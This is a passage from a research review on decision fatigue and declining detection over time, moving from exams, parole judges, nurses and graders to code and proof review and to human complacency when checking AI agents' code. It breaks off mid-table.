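The PISA test, which compares 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science across countries, provides large-scale data on performance during sustained mental work. It takes two hours, and the order of the questions varies randomly between students, so later questions are no harder on average. Balart and Oosterveen (2019), in *Females show more sustained performance during test-taking than males*, analysed the 2009 results from 74 countries and regions. In Ireland, their main example, both boys and girls became less likely to answer correctly as the test went on.

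Boys' performance declined more than girls' in 71 of the 74 places, and the difference was statistically significant in 56 of them. Irish boys and girls did equally well on the first question, but girls were five percentage points more likely to get the last one right. Since the girls had declined too, the boys must have declined by more than five percentage points over the two hours.

Students' accuracy fell even though the questions were varied and fairly difficult, so demanding work does not fully protect people from decline. But PISA scores don't affect students' grades, and many students may have stopped trying. Others may have run out of time. Balart and Oosterveen tested whether personality, effort or test-taking strategy explained the difference between boys and girls, and found no solid evidence that any of them did.

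In 42 countries, students who were more interested in reading kept up their performance better during a long reading test. This fits the idea that engagement helps people sustain performance, although keen readers may also be better readers, who find the test easier.

Results from other tests vary widely. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites work by Albano, who found that questions in a first-grade reading test were 8% harder in the middle of the test than at the beginning. In the GRE, a test for admission to US graduate schools, moving a question from early to late lowered the share of correct answers by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3, depending on the question. If review is similar, detection late in a session will decline much more for some kinds of fault than for others, and a study that planted only one kind could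 give a badly wrong estimate of the overall decline.

*The item position effects in international examinations* (Sideridis, Hamed and Jaffari, 2023) found that question position had almost no overall effect in a Saudi licensing exam for teachers, which presented the same questions in five different orders. About 11% of the comparisons were statistically significant at first, but none remained so after correction for the number of comparisons. Position mattered in nearly half of the tests when men were compared with women, so there may be changes within each group that the overall figure doesn't show.

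Adults seeking a licence have more reason to keep trying than teenagers taking PISA, which might explain the difference between those results and would fit the opportunity-cost account. Stakes can't be the only influence, though, since some GRE questions were much harder when they appeared late in the test.

### Parole judges

Everyone in these studies was taking a test. For skilled people at their own work, the usual term is decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse.

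The best-known example comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges averaged more than 22 years' experience. Each heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes a case, with one break for a snack and another for lunch.

At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell gradually to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest decision, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. Almost half of the rulings counted as refusals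 were postponements.

The number of cases a judge had heard predicted the rulings better than elapsed time did. But the two were so closely correlated (r = 0.72) that it is hard to tell from the data which one matters.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the conclusion holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to the timing of meals. They obtained data on another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers and a parole judge. They argued that prisoners heard soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer. If lawyers improve a prisoner's chances, the success rate will fall during a session even if the judge does not tire.

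Glöckner, in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that sensible planning could also produce part of the decline. Suppose a judge who never tires grants half of all requests, takes seven minutes over each grant and five over each refusal, and has 35 minutes before lunch. The judge can tell roughly how long a case will take and ends the session if the next one would run over. The first five cases always fit, and the judge grants half of them. A sixth case fits only if enough of the earlier ones were refusals, and the judge grants 27% of the sixth cases heard. A seventh case fits only if all seven are refusals, so the judge grants none of them.

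This explanation requires judges to know something about the next case before they decide whether to take it. Danziger and colleagues report that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team of four that included two researchers from the original study, studied the same courts again in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. In 804 newly collected rulings, the chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, a large effect but only about half the original one. The decline did not depend on whether prisoners had a lawyer, and 11 other characteristics were balanced across early and late cases. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length.

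There is some doubt about how that order was set. According to the 2011 paper, it depended mostly on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues report that officials said the prison service set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it, and that only about 40% of the prisoners had a lawyer. They also cite a study of asylum judges that found the reverse pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

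The judges' rulings probably changed within a session, though by less than the famous figures suggest. Some people have drawn large conclusions from those figures, but Chatziathanasiou (2022) warns in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* against using such a doubtful effect to argue for AI in law.

### Nurses on overlapping shifts

Researchers have since studied decision fatigue in medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites the parole study as evidence, along with studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics or opioids later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients they saw in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

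However, clinics usually arrange appointments in advance, and patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early. To avoid this problem, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used data from a Swedish medical advice line. Callers don't choose their nurse, and calls reach the nurses in nearly random order. The nurse rates how urgently the caller needs to see someone, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately".

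The morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the early afternoon. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups answered calls from the same pool of patients, and the same nurses rotated between the shifts.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would avoid effort by more often giving their usual rating for a given kind of complaint, and by rating cases as more urgent to be safe. The researchers fixed these predictions and their analysis before they had access to the data, and a journal accepted the plan in advance, so they could not search through many analyses afterwards for one that showed fatigue.

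Their full dataset covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, of which 9,648 fell within the overlap and met their criteria. Neither prediction held. Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls 0.07 of a level more urgent than those who had just started, with a plausible range from zero to about 0.15 of a level. They were hardly more likely to give their usual rating. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after a break, when nurses took at least five calls in quick succession on each side of the break. The small differences were in the opposite direction to the one decision fatigue predicts. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

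Comparing tired and fresh nurses at the same hour removed most of the apparent decision fatigue in these data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A researcher who looked only at this rise could easily have reached the opposite conclusion and attributed it to fatigue. But people who call at midnight may be more seriously ill than people who call at eight, and other clinics have closed by then.

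Many earlier studies lack this protection. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare. Andersson and colleagues say that most research in the field looks for patterns in existing records without a preset plan or a clear idea of what fatigue should change. Even a large number of positive studies is weak evidence when almost any change over the day can count as a sign of fatigue.

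The nurses' result is good evidence that people can do several hours of skilled, difficult work without their decisions shifting. It applies less directly to someone who reads code all afternoon, because the nurses had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks, followed a computer system that guided their questions, and spoke to a new person every ten minutes or so. Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt, although 26 calls presumably tired them somewhat.

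They also had no independent record of which ratings were correct. If tired nurses had rated some serious cases too low and some trivial ones too high, the average could have stayed the same.

### Changing standards and losing ability

University graders, unlike the nurses, seem to show this shift in standards. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied records from Canvas, a system universities use to collect and mark assignments. Assignments that a grader reached later tended to receive lower scores and more negative, less polite comments. Georgetown University's *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading* puts the difference in scores at three to four points out of 100.

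Canvas normally lists students by surname, so position in the pile is not random. But a surname is a poor guide to the quality of an assignment, and Pei and colleagues adjusted for students' sex, ethnicity and earlier grades. Their best evidence comes from graders who chose to work from Z to A. These graders gave lower scores to students whose names came early in the alphabet. A real difference in ability between students with early and late surnames would not have reversed with the order of marking.

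The graders may have become harsher, or they may have learned the common mistakes and started to catch more of them. Pei and colleagues tried to tell which by counting how often students questioned or disputed their grades. Students marked later did so more often, which the researchers took as a sign that marking had got worse. But a student with a low score and a curt comment has more reason to complain even if the score is right, so the complaints don't show which explanation is correct.

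Average scores can't settle it either, as an invented example shows. A grader marks 20-step solutions, each with 4 wrong steps, and takes off a point for each step that seems wrong. The first row of the table describes a fresh grader with the same sensitivity and criterion as the observer at the start of the report (d′ = 2.0, c = 0.2). In the second row, d′ is the same but c has fallen to −0.2. In the last row, d′ has fallen to 1.4 and c has risen to 0.33.

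| | Wrong steps caught, out of 4 | Correct steps marked wrong, out of 16 | Points taken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh grader | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Readier to take off points | 3.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Worse at telling right from wrong | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 |

Scores fall by almost two points when the grader becomes more willing to take off points, even though the grader is still as good at telling correct work from mistakes and catches more of the mistakes. Scores stay the same when the grader gets worse at telling them apart, so looking only at scores would give the wrong idea of which grader has declined.

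The parole study has the same limitation. Nobody knows which prisoners ought to have been released, so a falling approval rate could mean that judges became too strict or that they had been too generous earlier in the day. The direction of such a shift also seems to depend on which decision is easiest. A tired parole judge may find it easiest to refuse, while a code reviewer with a queue waiting probably finds it easiest to approve, which would let more faults through.

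To detect a loss of ability, researchers need to know the right answer for each item. Exams have right answers, so the PISA decline is informative even though the students were not experts. Few professional decisions have a known right answer, but some can be checked against what happens later. The integrative review describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. This is evidence that skilled people performed worse, not just that their standards changed. But the analysts' busy days were not random, and companies may be harder to predict when there is a lot of news.

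Bank lending comes closer to providing cases in a fair order and outcomes that can be checked later. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* attributes poor lending decisions to fatigue among credit officers, who could not choose their cases because an electronic system passed applications to them in sequence. Riskier applications might still arrive at particular hours, even if they are assigned to officers at random. The researchers therefore also tested whether the time of day predicted repayment, and concluded that the objections to the parole study did not apply to theirs. Even so, some loans fail because the borrower was unlucky, and those failures are not evidence about the officer's judgement.

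## Time, order and missed faults in code and proof review

A researcher can put a known fault into a program and count how many reviewers find it, whereas nobody can be certain that a parole ruling was right. Software engineers have run such experiments for decades, but most compare reading methods, amounts of code or the order of files, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of time on task.

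### The advice to stop after an hour

Programmers often hear that nobody should review code for more than 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch. *Modern Code Review*, a current course text by Duerschmid, lists this among the "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension". It cites, among other works, a 2006 book by Jason Cohen, the founder of SmartBear, which sells code review software.

The book describes a ten-month study at Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed changes to a teleconferencing product. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that they used SmartBear's own tool and completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary in AgileConnection, reports that reviewers found fewer faults per line when changes were longer than 200 to 400 lines, and when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear combined these results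 and reasoned that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour.

That does not follow, because a maximum speed sets only a minimum time. Someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour stays within both limits but takes two hours. SmartBear also appealed to its own evidence, other studies and what is "generally known" about concentrated effort, but the summary gives no figures for detection over time.

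Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the full chapter, reports that it does describe a stark drop in effectiveness after about an hour. But the data were poorly suited to explaining such a drop:

- SmartBear reported totals for whole reviews. These allow a comparison of long reviews with short ones, which may have involved different kinds of code, but not of the late and early minutes of the same review.
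- Nobody knew how many faults the code contained, so nobody could calculate what share the reviewers found.
- The fault counts came from 300 reviews picked at random, and 61% of those turned up no faults. A "fault" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, which covers much more than errors of reasoning.
- One fault in a 20-line change counts as 50 per thousand lines. Small changes will therefore produce the highest scores even if reviewers are equally careful with changes of every size.

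A later book gives a different source for the advice. O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review* comes from a chapter that Java Code Geeks' *Not doing Code Reviews?* also attributes to Cohen. The chapter includes a graph in which people find one fault every ten minutes for about an hour, then the rate suddenly drops. It credits the graph to a 2000 paper, which O'Reilly's bibliography identifies as *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood.

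The abstract of that paper is about why some faults are hard to find, which is a different problem. Many of the hardest were "delocalised", meaning that a reader had to combine information from several parts of the program to recognise them. A related paper by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, describes three of their experiments. Third-year computer science students inspected about 100 lines of Java an hour, in sessions of 90 minutes to two hours.

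If the graph comes from one of these experiments, the students may have found fewer faults later because they had reached the end of the code. Suppose a program contains 12 evenly spaced faults, and a student reads it in an hour and recognises every second one. The student finds a fault every ten minutes for the first hour and then almost none, because a second reading can only turn up faults the student missed the first time. The student could be just as alert after 90 minutes as at the start.

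Even at face value, the graph does not look like a vigilance decrement. In vigilance tasks, most of the decline comes in the first half-hour, but these readers were still finding faults at a steady rate then. This evidence doesn't show that reviewers get worse after an hour, though that may still be a sensible time for a break.

### Reading speed

The evidence on speed is better. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers following the Personal Software Process, in which people record their own time and faults. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the faults, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the faults in their code reviews and nearly two-thirds in their design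 reviews.

These developers were checking their own work, so they knew what each line was for. Someone reviewing AI-written code has to work that out, and may need to read more slowly to do equally well.

A reviewer who speeds up late in a long session may miss more faults even if their attention never lapses. Doubling the pace from 200 to 400 lines an hour cuts the average time per line from 18 seconds to nine.

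### The first file and the last

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a file's place in the list affects how well people review it, in *First Come First Served*. They collected 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had review comments from people.

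Files further down the list received fewer comments, although the correlation was modest (ρ = −0.20). The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. The last control matters because test files attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

Comments are only a rough guide to faults found. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) distinguishes review activity from review effectiveness. For example, a reviewer who has explained a problem in the first file may not repeat the comment in the fourth.

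Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, were asked to review a code change spanning five Java files, each about 50 lines long. They put one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the positions of those two files for about half of the participants. The participants did not know in advance that the code contained these faults.

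One error was a "corner case", which affects only a value at the edge of a range. Under the documented rules, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program double the shipping cost for British orders.

| Fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
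| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The effect of position was statistically significant for the corner case but not for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case fault were 64% lower, but the probability of finding it was only 41% lower.

The difference between the two effects is well within the range of chance (z is about 1.1), so it is not good evidence that position matters for one kind of fault and not the other. The combined figures are a better summary, and they show a drop of 17 percentage points.

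Much of that drop may have come from participants spending less time on the last file. On average, the first file was visible on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. We can roughly estimate the effect with the earlier formula for lasting signals, in which the share missed is e^(−D/τ). If participants find 57% of faults in 8.6 minutes, they should find about 45% in 6.1 minutes. The shorter time would then account for about 12 of the 17 points.

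This estimate is crude because people don't necessarily read a file the whole time it is on the screen, and they may have spent some of the extra time on the first file getting oriented. Still, the figures fit the explanation that reviewers finish early better than the explanation that they keep looking but notice less.

File position is also an imperfect measure of time on task, because reviewers don't always read files in order. Bacchelli (2022) cites an earlier study in which reviewers began with the first file in just over half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. Some of Fregnan's participants may have read the "last" file early. If so, the experiment understates the difference between files read early and files read late.

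Most participants were unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced their chance of finding each fault, about three-quarters said no.

### Two large reviews in a row

Some of the most useful data on time come from an experiment on a different question. In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor. The first change was 31 lines long, and two larger ones of 233 and 490 lines followed in random order. The three changes contained 3, 10 and 9 faults, including some that the researchers had added. Half of the participants took more than 84 minutes over the whole experiment.

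| Average per person | First large change | Second large change |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 30.0 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| Faults found | 3.68 | 2.98 |
| Delocalised faults found | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Faults found per hour, from these averages | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Reviewers found 19% fewer faults in the second large change but spent 31% less time on it, so they found faults slightly faster than before. They seem to have cut the work short rather than suffered a vigilance decrement, as with the last file in Fregnan's experiment and much as the opportunity-cost account would predict. The drop in time was smaller among developers who took part in a quiet room at their company, and Baum and colleagues saw signs that this group was more motivated.

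The number of faults participants found was barely correlated with how many hours they had worked that day or how fresh they felt (τ = −0.08 in both cases, on a scale from −1 to 1).

Results for one type of fault, calls with two values in the wrong order, support the same conclusion. People found this fault 76% of the time in the small change. The 490-line change had two such faults, and people found 17 out of a possible 50 when they reviewed that change first and 18 out of 50 when they reviewed it second. The amount of code made a large difference, but the experiment detected no effect from an extra half-hour of reviewing beforehand. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger change had overloaded people or led them to make less effort.

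The experiment may understate the effect of time, because 37 people gave up during the large reviews and the results exclude them. The code also had far more faults than most code. One participant wrote, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Finding something every few minutes may have kept people interested, which would fit the idea that people relax their attention only when signals are rare.

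The experiment was designed mainly to test working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. To measure this, 45 of the participants remembered letters while doing arithmetic. People with better working memory found more delocalised faults (τ = 0.24), but they did no better at finding faults visible in one place (τ = −0.01). The first correlation is modest, and time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor.

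Neither Fregnan's experiment nor Baum's used AI-written code. Both tested faults that a reviewer can check against something explicit, such as a comment or a function's definition. A design that is wrong for its purpose may not contradict anything explicit.

### How mathematicians check proofs

Research on proofs has focused on how people read them and whether readers agree, and much less on how long people can keep reviewing them. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians judging eight number theory arguments. When they doubted a step, they sometimes proved it rigorously, sometimes reasoned about it informally and sometimes tried it on examples.

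Examples can mislead even an attentive reader. Someone who tests a claim about all whole numbers on 3, 7 and 10 won't discover that it fails for 41. Weber also found that mathematicians read a proof differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it. It is hard to guess how they would read one written by an AI system.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were working out why one line followed from another.

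The mathematicians in that study sometimes disagreed about whether even a short argument was valid. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues then showed 109 mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus (*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, 2013). They disagreed about whether it was valid, and the applied mathematicians were more likely than the pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

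These mathematicians still accepted the argument after someone pointed out the gap, because they had a different standard for what a proof may leave out. Inattention alone therefore doesn't explain why they accepted it. An experimenter who counted every acceptance as a missed fault would record this difference of opinion as an error. To measure detection over time, a researcher needs faults that nearly every expert would accept as faults once they saw them.

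### Plans and designs

There is even less evidence about plans. The closest research is on software designs, which describe how a program will work before anyone writes it. Baum and colleagues mention two such studies. Raz and Yaung (1997) found that people inspecting designs in industry detected a larger share of faults when they had less to review. Hungerford and colleagues (2004) watched people review design diagrams and found that some strategies worked better than others.

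These studies, together with Kemerer and Paulk's design reviews, suggest that pace, workload and method matter for designs as they do for code. They do not measure how detection changes over a session. A software design also usually comes with a list of requirements to check it against, which many plans lack.

### Attention and understanding

A reviewer can miss a fault because their attention lapses, which may become more likely with time on task. They can also read the faulty passage carefully and not recognise the fault, which could happen in the first minute.

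A simple model shows how the two combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

detection = k × a

Here a is the chance that the reviewer is attentive when they read the relevant passage, and k is the chance that they recognise the fault if they are. Suppose a falls from 0.95 to 0.80 during a session while k stays the same.

| Fault | Detection early (a = 0.95) | Detection late (a = 0.80) | Loss in percentage points | Share of early detections lost |
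|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious (k = 0.95) | 90% | 76% | 14 | 16% |
| Conceptual (k = 0.30) | 28.5% | 24% | 4.5 | 16% |
| Conceptual, needs five attended steps in a row (k = 0.30) | 23% | 10% | 13 | 58% |

The obvious fault is like a signal in a vigilance task, which people recognise if they are paying attention. When attention fades, its detection rate drops by 14 percentage points. The rate for the conceptual fault drops by less than five, because reviewers miss most such faults even when attentive. A study could easily fail to detect such a small decline, and the result might be mistaken for evidence that conceptual review is immune to the vigilance decrement.

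The last row leads to the opposite conclusion, that lost attention would harm some kinds of review more than it harms a watch. Some faults are visible only to a reader who has followed a whole chain of reasoning. For example, the fifth step of a proof may contradict a condition in the first. If the reader has to attend to all five steps, the chance of finding the fault is k × a⁵, and a modest loss of attention removes more than half of the detections.

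The calculation for five steps assumes that lapses occur independently at each step. But a reader who drifts off may miss a whole page and then read the next one attentively. If the reader always attends to all five steps or misses all five, detection falls only from 28.5% to 24%, as it does for a single step.

Rereading also helps. If readers notice half of their lapses and reread those steps with full attention, detection of the five-step fault falls from 26% to 18%, instead of from 23% to 10%.

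Fregnan's results suggest that lapses late in a review are not the main reason people miss faults. Participants missed 43% of the faults in the first file, when they were presumably fresh, and 60% of those in the last, so most of the misses in the last file would probably have happened without any decline in attention. If their chance of attending at the start was 0.95, as in the model, k would have been about 0.6.

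Baum's data allow a rough check on the idea that faults spread over several places (delocalised faults) are more likely to be missed when attention lapses. People found an average of 3.02 other faults in the first large change and 2.30 in the second, a fall of 24%. If lapses alone caused this fall, the 24% reduction should have applied twice to a fault that required attention in two separate places. Detection of delocalised faults would then have fallen by about 42%, from 0.66 per person to 0.38, but it stayed level at 0.68.

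This result counts against the fragile version of the model, but not decisively. People found less than one delocalised fault each, so the averages are imprecise. They may have got to know the program during the first large review, which would have raised k for faults that depend on how its parts fit together. They may also have become stricter about what counted as a fault and stopped reporting minor problems. The faults visible in one place included misspelled messages, which an impatient reviewer might well leave unreported.

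Faults missed through inattention need a different remedy from faults missed through lack of knowledge. A rest may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who doesn't know that two simultaneous requests can corrupt a file needs help from someone who does.

There is some evidence that a second reviewer helps. Slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe an experiment at the telecommunications company Lucent that followed 88 inspections of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, over 18 months. Inspections with two reviewers were more effective than those with one, but four reviewers did no better than two. When separate teams inspected the same code, they found few of the same faults. The teams may have understood different things, or their attention may have lapsed in different places.

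## Rare errors, trust and habituation in checking AI work

A reviewer may check an AI agent's code less carefully in June than in January, even in the first ten minutes of the working day. Time on task can't explain this decline, because the reviewer has just started. Perhaps serious faults have turned out to be rare, or the agent has proved reliable, or the reviewer has seen so many similar changes that each one makes less of an impression.

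The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when few items contain one. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has been reliable. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a kind of item they have seen many times, which would take weeks or months in review. The same reviewer may experience all three, because an agent that seldom makes mistakes also produces a long run of similar, sound changes. But the effects act at different speeds and need different remedies.

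| | What brings it on | How quickly it acts | Does a short rest help? | What else should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long, unbroken watch | Mostly within half an hour | Yes | Feedback |
| Prevalence effect | Few items contain a fault | Within dozens of items, as people learn the rate | No | More frequent faults, real or seeded |
| Automation complacency | A reliable system, or one with a good reputation | From the first item, or within about 20 minutes | Probably not | Seeing the system fail, or having fewer other tasks |
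| Habituation | Many similar items | Weeks or months | No | Reviewing something else for a while |

If a team's reviewers miss more faults in the afternoon but recover overnight, the problem is probably time on task. If they miss as many in the morning as in the afternoon, extra breaks are unlikely to help.

### Rare targets

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a picture contained none, so they seem to have stopped looking sooner, as Fregnan's participants did with the last file.

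*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical images, unlike the brief signals in vigilance experiments, stay on the screen until the expert moves on. The same is true of code, so two of the main objections to applying the clock test to review don't apply to the prevalence effect.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in more than prevalence, though, since the radiologists in the later session presumably knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

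Some misses in these tasks are slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "no" can get into the habit of pressing that key and sometimes press it too soon. In one experiment, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A code reviewer who approves a change by reflex can also withdraw the approval, so these slips may cause fewer misses in review.

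Faults in code are not especially rare if a fault is anything worth changing. At Cisco, reviewers found at least one in 39% of the sampled reviews. But people's ability to spot a target seems to depend on how often that kind of target appears, as well as on the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though the rarest items may also have been less familiar. If reviewers behave the same way, regularly flagging variable names won't keep them alert to a security hole that turns up once a year.

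*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to reduce the effect, most of which failed. The effect persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering, showed them half of the display at a time, or used an eye tracker to point out areas they had not looked at. Filming people improved their detection in general but did not reduce the effect. These results give reason to doubt that a compulsory waiting period before approval would improve code review much.

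Adding extra targets worked better. In the first of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, and one display in ten contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T and were followed by feedback. The researchers interpreted this as a gain in sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise. But the students reported a T in only about 1% of the displays without one, so a change in criterion would have been hard to see.

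The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O, the extra displays helped them find each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in those displays. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes resembling the extra targets but inspected no more of the items. If code review works the same way, planting examples of missing input checks would help reviewers find other missing input checks but do little to help them find design faults. Inserting known cases may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

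For faults that a reviewer would recognise on sight, how common the faults are probably predicts performance better than how long the reviewer has been working. It is a less useful predictor for conceptual faults, which a reviewer may fail to recognise however common they are.

### Reliable automation

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who worked alongside an automated system that occasionally failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people were very good at noticing failures, and varying its reliability made no difference.

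Many systems fail much less often than that one did. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore tested how well people noticed one failure in a 30-minute session. Participants who monitored simulated aircraft engines while also steering and managing fuel were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. So were participants who did a simple vigilance task. Participants who only monitored the engines noticed the failure equally well early and late.

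The vigilance decrement appeared on the simple watch, but not on the more complex monitoring task when people could concentrate on it. However, with one failure per person, each participant contributed only one yes-or-no result, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

Developers who set aside an hour to review an agent's work are like the participants who only monitored the engines. Those who write their own code while an agent works in another window are more like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel, so they should be at greater risk of complacency.

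People can check an engine gauge at a glance, but checking an agent's code may take an hour. A reviewer therefore saves much more time by trusting the agent, and may be tempted to do so even when they have no other tasks.

### Teachers and recruiters

Two experiments tested complacency with AI output. In one, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, teachers corrected scores labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. The gap they left uncorrected was 22% larger under the AI label. The practical importance of this relative difference depends on the size of the gap under the human label. A label can affect people from the first score, before they have any experience of the system. The result is therefore evidence of trust that teachers brought with them, and doesn't show that they became less careful as they worked.

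In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from either a better or a worse AI system. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate assessments. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

These participants were skilled and did their usual kind of work, so the experiments are more relevant to review than most vigilance research. However, a score or recommendation is a short answer that someone can compare with their own judgement, while a code reviewer has to judge hundreds of lines, usually without having written their own version.

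### When less checking is reasonable

Checking a reliable system less can also be sensible. The earlier formula for lasting signals gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a change contains a fault with probability p, and a missed fault costs as much as K minutes of the reviewer's time. With D as the reading time and τ as the average time needed to notice the fault, the expected cost in minutes is

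cost = D + p · K · e^(−D/τ)

This is lowest when

share missed = e^(−D/τ) = τ / (p · K)

provided that p · K is greater than τ. If it isn't, the change is not worth reading at all. The table uses invented values of 5 minutes for τ and 500 minutes for K.

| Changes that contain a fault | Best reading time | Share of faults missed | Faults missed per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 10% | 10 |
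| 5% | 8.0 minutes | 20% | 10 |
| 2% | 3.5 minutes | 50% | 10 |

As faults become rarer, the reviewer in this model reads for less than a third as long and misses five times the share of faults, but the same number of faults get through. A falling detection rate therefore does not always mean that review has become worse.

The argument depends on reviewers knowing the true fault rate, which they can only guess from the faults they notice. A careless reviewer notices few of them, concludes that the agent is reliable and reads even less.

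The remaining faults may also be harder to find. If agents stop making obvious mistakes, p falls but τ rises. With faults in 5% of changes, doubling τ to 10 minutes raises the best reading time from 8.0 minutes to 9.2. A reviewer may therefore need to spend longer on each change from a better agent.

### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over several months in how people review AI-written code. They used public records of pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

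| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
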